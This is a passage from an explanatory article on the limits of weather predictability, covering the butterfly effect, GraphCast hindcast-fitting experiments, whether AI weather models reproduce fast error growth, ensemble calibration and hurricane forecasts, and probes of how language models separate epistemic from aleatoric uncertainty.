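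Slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), set out the sum. Suppose an error spoils eddies of one size within about one eddy lifetime, then spoils eddies twice as large, and so on. The lifetime depends on the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how much kinetic energy the flow has at each wavenumber k (a large k means small eddies):

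lifetime = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the lifetime by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies last for a time T, then

limit = T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

With a lifetime of five days for the largest eddies, the limit would be about 13.5 days.

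The result depends on the spectrum. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the sum is finite only when p is less than 3. When p equals 3, eddies of every size have the same lifetime, and each halving adds the same amount of time, as in the 1963 system. Here is the forecast range for both spectra, in multiples of T, if the largest eddies are 1,000 km across:

| Size of the eddies where errors begin | p = 5/3 | p = 3 |
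|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1.00 | 1 |
| 500 km | 1.63 | 2 |
| 250 km | 2.03 | 3 |
| 125 km | 2.28 | 4 |
| About 1 km | 2.69 | 11 |
| Infinitely small | 2.70 | No limit |

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model. Lorenz emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of whole weather systems, where theory and observation favour a spectrum with a slope of 3. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and argues that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. But a steep spectrum at large scales doesn't remove the limit if the shallower one holds at smaller scales. The steep range adds a few equal terms to the start of the sum of the times errors take to spread between scales, and the rest of the sum still converges. The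 objection therefore casts more doubt on particular estimates of the limit than on its existence.

In 2024 Palmer wrote that no one had rigorously proved or disproved the argument's conclusion. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) relies on simulations and the record of real forecasts. It describes the effect as intermittent, so some weather can be predicted further ahead than other weather.

Scientists also disagree about whether a real butterfly could cause a tornado. In a letter to Physics Today titled *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argued that molecular friction would wipe out the disturbance from the butterfly's wings first. Palmer (2024) replied, under the same title, that even the motions of single molecules might matter. The answer hardly affects how far ahead weather can be predicted, because with the 5/3 spectrum, eddies smaller than 1 km contribute less than 1% of that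 time, and forecasters cannot measure every cloud.

### Practical and intrinsic limits

The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with the measurements and models they have. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict with a perfect model and almost perfect measurements. Chaos theory alone does not give either limit in days, because it guarantees that predictability decays but, as Lorenz (1975) wrote, "says nothing about the rate of decay".

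Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar figure of two weeks to Charney and colleagues (1966) rather than to Lorenz. Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If errors kept doubling steadily, better measurements would keep extending the forecast range, so this calculation could not by itself establish an intrinsic limit.

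Craig and Selz estimated both limits for large-scale weather in the mid-latitudes in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*. They ran a physics-based model from slightly different starting states, first with differences typical of current measurement errors and then with smaller ones. They counted a forecast as useful until the energy of the differences between runs reached half its maximum, which corresponds to an anomaly correlation of about 0.6. A correlation of 1 means the forecast departures from normal weather match the real ones perfectly.

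| Conditions | Useful range |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's actual forecasts | 7 days |
| Perfect model, current initial errors | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, initial errors cut to about a tenth | 13 days |

Reducing initial errors tenfold extends how far ahead weather can be predicted by about four and a half days, but a second tenfold reduction would add almost nothing. In the 1963 system, each reduction would add the same amount of time.

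Most of the room for improvement is therefore in the estimate of the starting state. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. New instruments are only one way to improve that estimate. Craig and Selz report that ECMWF's forecasts gained 1.1 days of range between 2002 and 2018. A fixed forecasting system using the observations from those years gained only 0.3 days, so the better observing network explains about a quarter of the gain, and better models and better use of the data explain the rest.

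Other estimates of the intrinsic limit are similar. According to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) put it at about two weeks on average, at a time when reliable forecasts reached nine or ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite higher-resolution simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Those figures are longer partly because a forecast stops being useful well before its errors reach their maximum. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because physics-based models share many assumptions about how small errors grow.

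The limit depends on what is being forecast. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) notes that the two-week figure refers to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale pattern about 5.5 km up. Rain from individual storm systems can be predicted only a day or two ahead, and the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone one to three days ahead. A model may be right to hedge about exactly where a thunderstorm will occur next week, even if it should be fairly sure of the broader pattern.

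### The GraphCast experiment

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with short forecasts. GraphCast predicts the global weather six hours ahead, and repeatedly feeding its output back in extends the forecast to days or weeks.

For each date, they ran GraphCast from the ERA5 starting state and compared every six-hour step with the weather in ERA5. They then calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the total error, moved all the values in the direction that reduced it, and ran the forecast again. After many rounds on a two-day forecast, they lengthened it by three days and continued. Physics-based forecasting uses similar methods, but the calculation takes a great deal of computing over long periods, whereas with a neural network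 it takes fairly little.

They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, adjusting each to fit 14 days of weather. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Because this measure squares the errors, an 86% reduction means the typical error shrank by about 63%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the process to 32 days. These forecasts of 500 hPa height kept an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 for 27.5 days, and their skill remained statistically significant until day 33.

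The same 732 starting states improved another model's forecasts much less. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, improved most at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the adjustments suited GraphCast in particular.

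Some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in ERA5. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, forecast errors fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments tailored to each date using the weather that followed.

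### What hindsight can do

A real forecaster does not have that information, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding such starting states in real time is an unsolved problem. Even the existence of a good starting state may not show that the weather was predictable.

A deterministic rule can reproduce a series of random coin tosses without helping to predict the next one. One such rule starts with a number between 0 and 1 and records heads if it is at least one half and tails otherwise. It then doubles the number, drops any whole part and repeats. Starting from 0.6875, it gives heads, tails, heads, heads. Anyone who has seen 30 tosses of a fair coin can find a starting number that reproduces all of them, because each toss determines one more of the number's binary digits. But the tosses were still random, and the chance of heads on the next one is still 50%.

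Vonich and Hakim found that small differences between two runs of GraphCast, an AI weather model, double about once a day. Over four weeks, a difference that doubles daily grows by a factor of about 270 million, so keeping a forecast on course for that long requires far more precise starting values than any instrument could supply. They limited most of their fits to 14 days because 32-bit numbers were not precise enough for longer ones, and used 64-bit numbers for the 32-day fits.

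GraphCast is only partly comparable to the coin rule. The rule can reproduce any sequence, but GraphCast's starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32-day record it has to match. The adjustments to that state were also no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. GraphCast probably couldn't follow real weather for a month without capturing much of how large weather systems develop. The experiment is good evidence that it does capture this, but much weaker evidence about the intrinsic limit on prediction.

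Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Traditional studies define the limit as the time it takes two nearly identical states to become as different as two random ones. Vonich and Hakim instead define it as the time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. By their definition, the coin rule has no limit, even when it imitates a fair coin.

The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. Hindsight could still explain this, even though the fitting used nothing after day 14. Any forecast that is close to the truth on day 14, for whatever reason, should beat one that has already failed, and should keep doing so for about as long as an ordinary forecast lasts.

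### Helpful mistakes

An inaccurate starting state can improve a forecast by offsetting the model's own errors. If a watch loses a minute a day, setting it five minutes fast makes it wrong now but right in five days. Tobias Selz raised this objection in *30-day forecast*, a news article by Voosen (2025). Selz saw no evidence that the adjusted states were closer to the real atmosphere, and suggested that they might just be ideal for GraphCast. He also suspected that any disturbance could close the extended forecast window again, and doubted that AI models can settle the question when they lack the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this lack to coarse training data.

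Vonich and Hakim answer several objections of this kind. One is that the adjustments might be adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that exploit a quirk of a neural network. They reply that each 14-day fit has to match 56 consecutive states, that the error stopped falling at a similar level across the dates, and that the adjustments form a physically sensible pattern. They also checked that the forecasts had not improved merely by becoming smoother, which can lower squared error without adding information.

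They repeated the experiment for 12 dates with MERRA-2, a separate reconstruction of past weather, and the errors fell by at least as much. So the result does not depend on checking GraphCast against the dataset it was trained on. The repeat experiment does not rule out helpful mistakes, because it still used GraphCast.

Their boldest reply is to suggest that small-scale errors have only a weak influence on large weather systems, contrary to the butterfly effect. They argue that if such errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast of the real weather for a month. This argument has a gap because, as the coin rule shows, a deterministic model fitted with hindsight can follow events that nobody could have predicted. Their conclusion may still be right. Peter Dueben of ECMWF told Voosen that he had long doubted the importance of the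 butterfly effect for weather forecasting, and James Doyle of the US Naval Research Laboratory considered the size of its influence an open question.

### Adjusting the model instead

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, later tested how well the source of the improvement could be identified. They kept the ERA5 starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 dates in 2017, using low-rank adaptation, which adds a compact correction to a network's weights. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, 0.25% of the model's total, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 numbers reduced it by 71%. One therefore cannot tell from a large improvement whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

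They then adjusted both the starting state and GraphCast's weights, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Any other improvement had to come from the weights. Without this requirement, the adjusted starting states reduced the error in 500 hPa height over ten days by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. Using the adjusted weights as well brought GraphCast's total reduction to 75%.

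Much of the original improvement therefore did not require a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere. Even the part that helped both models may not have come from one, because both were trained on ERA5 and could share its errors. The adjusted weights were not a general improvement to GraphCast either, since they made its day-five forecasts 9% worse when used without the matching starting state. They may correct errors that arise only in particular weather, or they may just fit the record of those ten days.

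In a final experiment, Vonich and Hakim gave GraphCast a separate correction for each day of the forecast. This reduced the average error over ten days by 87%, compared with 76–80% for the methods that made one fixed adjustment. They acknowledge that allowing so many corrections makes overfitting more plausible, and that the result "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

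A more direct test would be to fit the starting state only to weather that has already happened, then forecast from it. If the fitted states are closer to the real atmosphere, those forecasts should be more accurate than ordinary ones. Until some of them outperform ordinary forecasts well into the third or fourth week, about two weeks remains the best estimate of how far ahead large-scale mid-latitude weather can be predicted.

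## Whether AI weather models reproduce the limit

Physics-based weather models have a predictability limit because they simulate the small, fast motions that cause it. Most AI weather models instead learn from records of past weather, and their design doesn't guarantee that small errors will grow as they do in the atmosphere. In a model without this limit, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

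### Testing with smaller and smaller errors

To test whether a model reproduces the butterfly effect, researchers make several copies of an estimate of the current weather and add a different small error to each. They run a forecast from every copy and measure how quickly the forecasts spread apart, then repeat with smaller errors. If the model reproduces the effect, the smaller errors will grow faster than the larger ones.

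AI models first faced this test in 2023, when Pangu-Weather showed no sign of the faster growth. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), followed up that pilot study of their own with six AI models. For comparison they used ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Every run started from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. Each model made five forecasts, with starting errors as small as 0.1% of those in real forecasts. The researchers measured how far the five forecasts differed in their winds about 9 km up:

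spread = variance of the eastward wind + variance of the northward wind

On ICON's finest grid, with points 2.5 km apart, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Tiny errors first changed where individual storm clouds formed. Waves and air flowing out from the cloud tops then carried the differences farther, until they grew to the scale of whole weather systems. After two days the growth had slowed to about one doubling a day.

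Selz and Craig then ran the models for 45 days with ten sizes of starting error. They counted a forecast as useful until its spread reached a quarter of the maximum, and calculated how much time a given proportional cut in the errors would gain:

limit index = 1 − (time gained when errors are tiny / time gained when errors are large)

"Large" means between 10% and 100% of current errors, and "tiny" means between 0.1% and 1%. If a tenfold cut adds four days when errors are large but only one day when they are tiny, the index is 0.75. An index of 0 indicates no limit, and an index of 1 means that further cuts gain nothing. The models gave these limits:

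| Model | Limit on ordinary processors | Limit on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | 12–13 days | Not run |
| Pangu-Weather | None | None |
| Aurora | Not run | None |
| FourCastNet | None | Slight levelling off |
| NeuralGCM | None | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | About 17 days | About 15 days |
| GenCast | Not run | Slight levelling off |

Selz and Craig traced the apparent limits in the AI models to numerical noise. Developers usually run these models on graphics processors, often at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny errors being tested. On ordinary processors, the fast error growth disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size.

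Differences also grew in the wrong places in the AI models. In ICON, they appeared first where it was raining, whereas the AI models' rounding noise covered the map fairly evenly. At small scales, this noise stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level that real differences should reach. GraphCast would still have passed a test of forecast length alone, because its 15-day limit is close to the accepted figure.

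Neither Aurora nor NeuralGCM reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way, despite Aurora's size and NeuralGCM's built-in physics. Aurora has 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, and its developers trained it on a wide range of weather and climate data. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale motion from physical equations and uses a neural network only for smaller processes such as cloud formation.

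The test is limited because all the runs started from one date, though they covered the whole globe, and because it compared the AI models with another model rather than with the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a difference from a physics-based model doesn't by itself prove an AI model wrong. Still, ICON gave similar results at grid spacings from 20 to 80 km, while results differed between AI models and sometimes between runs of the same AI model on different hardware.

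### Models that generate their own spread

Newer AI models can produce many different forecasts from a single starting state by drawing random numbers. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of these models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. They ran 50 forecasts with each model from the same June date and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

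In all four models, the peak of the spread moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as it should. At a scale of about 400 km, the spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was at its maximum when the forecast began. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS matched this. NeuralGCM's spread started more than ten times lower and should have grown quickly, but it did not.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM, because a spread that is already at its maximum cannot grow. They also used the spread that each model normally produces instead of shrinking the starting errors step by step, so their results can't show whether a model has a finite limit.

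The researchers did find a separate physical fault in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. In ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, small-scale motions lost energy over the five-day forecast, which the researchers interpret as energy moving to larger scales. In the two AI models, energy built up at small scales instead, possibly because both draw their random numbers independently at each grid point. An ensemble can therefore have a realistic amount of spread even when the process that produces it is unrealistic.

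### What coarse data leaves out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which removes small or fast motions, or whole variables, from the training data. A network can't learn how errors grow in motions that its data doesn't contain. ERA5, the usual training record, comes from a weather model with a grid of about 31 km, which is too coarse to show individual storm clouds. Many AI models also learn only how the weather changes over 6 or 24 hours.

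One piece of evidence comes from networks the researchers trained to predict the previous day's weather from the current day's, using the same design and data as their forecasting networks. On ERA5, the forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and these "backcasts" for 6.5, where "useful" means an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 for 500 hPa height.

That should be practically impossible in a system with friction and mixing, as the spread of heat along a metal bar shows. A ripple in temperature with wavenumber k (a large k means a short ripple) fades over a time t by the factor

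e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how well the metal conducts heat. Suppose one ripple fades to 1% of its height in an hour. A ripple half as long fades to 0.01⁴, or one part in 100 million. Anyone who calculates backwards must multiply by 100 for the longer ripple and by 100 million for the shorter one, so the slightest error in the fine detail soon overwhelms the answer. A successful backcast therefore suggests that the network has learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, without most of the fine detail that would ruin the calculation.

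To test the explanation directly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical imitation of the atmosphere. It has eight large, slow variables arranged in a ring, each linked to 32 small, fast ones. With the researchers' settings, each large variable X changes at the rate

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of its 32 small variables)

The product term passes energy around the ring, −Xᵢ acts as friction, and 20 is a steady push. The final term is the effect of the small variables. A network given only the large variables has no direct data on this term, but it can learn the term's typical value in each situation.

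The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and the same measure of error. Half received only the large variables, and the rest received all the variables. Observations were spaced at the equivalent of about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours of weather. For each combination of variables and spacing, one network was trained to predict forwards and another backwards.

The networks that saw only large variables at 6-hour intervals behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, could predict the past, and showed no butterfly effect. The networks with complete data at 36-minute intervals behaved much more like the original equations. Tiny errors grew explosively, and attempts to predict the past soon failed. But these networks' forecasts of the large variables were about seven times less accurate.

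The difference in accuracy comes from how fast infinitesimal errors grow. In the original equations, they grow as fast in the large variables as in the small ones, because the small variables drive the errors in the large ones. In the network trained on coarse data, the growth rate for the large variables was about one-eighth as high.

### The Pangu-Weather comparison

Pangu-Weather can be used to check for the same pattern in a real forecasting system. Its developers trained four networks on ERA5, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and tiny errors began to grow much faster than larger ones.

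This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment. To forecast one day ahead, the one-hour network must run 24 times, each time starting from its previous output, including any errors. Its developers meant the shorter steps only to fill the gaps between longer ones. The network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains and could behave unphysically near the poles, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. In Lorenz 96, shorter steps did not restore the effect in networks that were given only the large variables.

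Selz and Craig offer a different explanation, based on errors in the training data. The error in each recorded state of the atmosphere is about a thousand times as large as the smallest errors in their test, so two nearly identical records could describe noticeably different real weather. A network that minimises its average error should give both records almost the same forecast. The slow growth of tiny errors may therefore be a correct response to imperfect data.

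Measurement error can't be the whole explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. That output has no measurement error, because the simulated weather is known exactly, but the networks still lacked the butterfly effect. Whether their Lorenz 96 networks showed it depended on how much of the system the data covered. Coarse data is therefore enough to remove the effect, though errors in ERA5 may also contribute.

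### How the omission can help

Leaving out small-scale motions in the atmosphere can improve a forecast because errors grow quickly in them. A finer grid adds these motions to a physics-based model. It still usually helps, because it reduces the need for simplified formulas to represent clouds and other small processes, but its benefit for large-scale forecasts shrinks as the grid gets finer.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models avoid much of this trade-off. A network can learn from past weather how storms usually affect the surrounding winds, without predicting each cloud. It includes the average effect of the small motions but not their rapid error growth. The Lorenz 96 results support this argument, but they don't show how much of real AI models' accuracy it explains.

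AI models now forecast the weather well after training on about 40 years of data. Meteorologists once had good reason to doubt that past data alone would be enough. An early approach was to find a day in the records that closely matched the present and see what happened next. Van den Dool estimated in 1994 that finding a close enough match would require about 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that such estimates "need to be revisited".

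A simplified calculation shows why the requirement can be so large. If a match requires 30 independent features of the weather to agree, each with a one in ten chance, then a given day matches with probability 10⁻³⁰, and finding a match would take about 10³⁰ days of records. A local pattern with only four such features would recur about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years.

Neural networks don't need a match for the whole globe, because they fit a smooth rule for how weather changes and can apply what they learn from an event in one region to similar conditions in another. Selz and Craig suggest that AI models succeed by finding and generalising local matches. The old estimate described the data needed for one method, but it was easy to mistake for a limit on all learning from data.

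### Forecasts with errors of realistic size

The butterfly effect has little influence on forecasts today, because it dominates only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Above that level, large-scale differences grow directly, and AI and physics-based models agree much better. In Selz and Craig's three-day runs, spread grew at a similar rate in all the models after about 48 hours, regardless of how it had grown earlier.

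Forecasters check whether an ensemble has the right amount of spread by comparing it with the error of the ensemble's average:

spread-to-error ratio = typical spread / typical error

A well-calibrated ensemble has a spread-to-error ratio of about 1. A ratio of 0.5 means errors are typically twice as large as the spread implies, so the ensemble is overconfident.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, does well on this measure. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained it on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Its ratio was usually close to 1, and its calibration was generally as good as or better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It was also significantly more accurate than that ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. A week before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan, GenCast gave a wide range of possible tracks, which narrowed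 as landfall approached.

Price and colleagues also built an ensemble from GraphCast by adding errors to its starting state, including extra ones to increase the spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident. GraphCast always gives the same forecast for the same starting state, so the ensemble's spread comes entirely from differences at the start. GenCast draws new random numbers at every step, so it can also represent uncertainty that arises during the forecast.

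Training can reward the right amount of spread directly. Several newer models use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an actual value y, it is

CRPS = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises error, and the second rewards spread. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10°C or 20°C, with equal probability. A model that always forecasts 15°C has an average penalty of 5. One that draws each forecast at random from 10°C and 20°C has an average penalty of 2.5. If it draws from 5°C and 25°C instead, the penalty is 5 again, because the forecasts are too spread out.

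ECMWF trained AIFS-ENS with a version of this score. Chen and colleagues found that its large-scale spread started below that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, caught up after about 12 hours, and then grew at the same rate. Their comparison is a limited check on calibration because it covers only one five-day period, but the result fits the pattern in Selz and Craig's runs.

Good calibration at each place doesn't guarantee good calibration for combinations of places. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that developers often apply CRPS to each variable and location separately. An ensemble could give the right chance of heavy rain in each of two neighbouring towns but the wrong chance of it in both at once, which matters if the towns share a river. They also warn that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking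 extremes, and good average calibration can easily hide such failures.

### How FGN separates the two kinds of uncertainty

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a newer DeepMind model that uses a different mechanism for each kind of uncertainty. FGN represents aleatoric uncertainty by drawing 32 random numbers at each six-hour step. These numbers adjust the network's calculations across the whole globe, so the resulting changes in the weather tend to be consistent from place to place. To represent epistemic uncertainty, the researchers trained four networks from different random starting weights. Each network makes 14 of the ensemble's 56 forecasts.

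As in other deep ensembles, disagreement between the networks gives the epistemic part of the spread, and variation within each network gives the aleatoric part. But the aleatoric part includes more than chance. Alet and colleagues count weather that the data doesn't resolve as aleatoric "from the perspective of the model", although finer measurements might reveal some of it. All 56 forecasts also start from the same estimate of the current weather, so the random numbers have to account for errors in that estimate too. Reducing those errors offers most of the potential for better forecasts. A meteorologist who took FGN's aleatoric part as irreducible would underestimate the value of new instruments.

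FGN's spread-to-error ratio was close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, and its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9% of the measures, by 6.5% on average. These results show that the total spread is about right. They don't test how FGN divides that spread between irreducible randomness and gaps that could be closed, because each day's weather happens only once and CRPS is the same for a given total spread however a model divides it.

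### The 2026 hurricane season

Alet and colleagues found that FGN predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead. They also built an experimental version of FGN that predicts cyclones directly. Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was making its cyclone model open source and that the forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

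DeepMind's forecasts then did well in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate of any publicly available model in the comparison, which did not include ECMWF's models. They also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind was about level with the Center on storm strength.

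One of the clearest successes came in October, when DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The National Hurricane Center had begun using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025.

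These results show that some of the error in expert forecasts was reducible, probably by making better use of existing measurements. The true gap may be smaller than 30%, because the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady from one update to the next. The forecasts looked only a few days ahead, well inside the two-week limit, so the results are not evidence against it.

The steadiness of a model's forecasts from one update to the next also helps show whether it is reacting to noise. The direction of a good forecast's next change should be unpredictable, since any predictable change should already be in the forecast. If a model's track regularly swings east and then back west, it is reacting to noise in some of those swings. For Hurricane Lowell, according to Lowry, DeepMind's forecasts at first jumped around far more than the official ones, but had substantially smaller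 errors overall. One storm is too little evidence to tell whether this jumpiness is a general fault.

ECMWF's AI model had a more obvious weakness in forecasting hurricane strength. In 2025 its forecasts were less accurate than historical averages. A small correction to the model's output cut the error by about two-thirds in tests on that season's storms. Beucler and colleagues link similar errors in other AI models to ERA5, which misrepresents the strength of tropical cyclones. Much of the error was a bias that developers could remove, though it could have been mistaken for chance in small-scale weather.

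### Missing the source of chance

In ordinary forecasting, the best AI ensembles don't seem to treat irreducible randomness as something they can predict. If they did, their forecasts would be overconfident, with errors much larger than the ensemble's spread. GenCast and FGN produce about the right range of outcomes, even though they don't simulate the process that makes weather unpredictable.

The missing process could still matter in some forecasts. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that its absence harms everyday forecasts, but they suggest that small errors may spread to larger scales much faster during heavy storms over continents, or when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise the same concern about forecasts several weeks ahead, which depend on errors growing at the right rate.

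The clearest danger is in using an AI model to find out what better measurements could achieve. Suppose a weather agency used Pangu-Weather to decide how much to spend on new satellites. In that model, every tenfold cut in starting errors would add about the same number of days to the forecast, with no limit. In ICON, the gains shrink once errors fall below a tenth of their current size, and the forecasts never last beyond 12 or 13 days. The agency would pay for precision that brought almost no benefit, and it would have had no reason to suspect this from Pangu-Weather's everyday forecasts.

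## Whether language models recognise randomness

Researchers can ask a language model directly whether a series is random, which they can't do with a weather model. They can also look in the model's activations, before it answers, for signs that it distinguishes randomness from missing knowledge. The two kinds of evidence don't agree well. Even fairly small models carry internal information about whether more knowledge would make an uncertain word predictable, but models asked about random data often describe patterns that aren't there.

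### Evidence inside the network

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model with good information about the lake should give nearly all the probability to one next word. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a model with complete information about the lake would spread the probability across many words. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use this example to introduce the question of whether a model's activations reveal if its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from text that has many reasonable continuations.

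Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran a small LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones with 30 and 65 billion, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. If the small model's prediction for a token was uncertain and the large model's was almost certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both predictions were uncertain, they labelled it aleatoric. They then trained a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label without using the large model.

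The two models tend to be unsure about the same tokens, which would make the task too easy. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, for example between 2 and 3 bits. That is about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely words. They also balanced the preceding token, so that the probe could not rely on rules such as "anything can follow a full stop". The probes had these AUROC scores after training on Wikipedia alone:

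| Test text | 30-billion stand-in | 65-billion stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The small model's entropy alone scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. The probes' high scores come from an easier version of the task, in which the large model was either almost certain or about as unsure as the small one. When the researchers included the cases in between, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter stand-in fell from 85% to about 75%. Probes on Pythia, another family of models, were weaker, scoring only 0.67 on code.

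### The in-context test

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need a larger model. They show the model one of its own guesses as if it were the answer and check whether the model copies it. To do this, they take a piece of text, add one of the model's most likely next tokens, insert a marker that starts a new document, and repeat the original text. They do this for several candidate tokens and record the lowest entropy among the resulting forecasts.

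A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy a candidate answer it is shown, as if it had just read the answer elsewhere. When many continuations are reasonable, seeing one of them gives the model little reason to expect it again. Johnson and colleagues' method of training on pairs of responses uses the same reasoning.

The researchers first checked that a network could learn to behave this way. They trained a small model, with about 100 million adjustable numbers, on artificial questions that each had a one-bit answer. A bit at the start of each question indicated which of two types it was. For one type, a random draw fixed the answer once, before training began. For the other, a new random draw set the answer every time the question appeared.

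In the paper's examples, the trained model initially gave both answers about equal probability, whichever type the question was. The researchers then showed it the same question with an answer attached. On fixed questions the model gave that answer more probability, even if it was wrong, but on resampled questions its probabilities did not change, so it had learned when to copy an example. However, the first bit revealed the type of question, so the model never had to work out which answers were random.

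On real text the test was much less reliable. It scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, 0.61 for the 30-billion model, and 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia, which is hardly better than guessing. Removing the marker between the two copies of the text lowered LLaMA 7B's score to 0.56. Real models probably copy from their prompts for many reasons besides a lack of knowledge.

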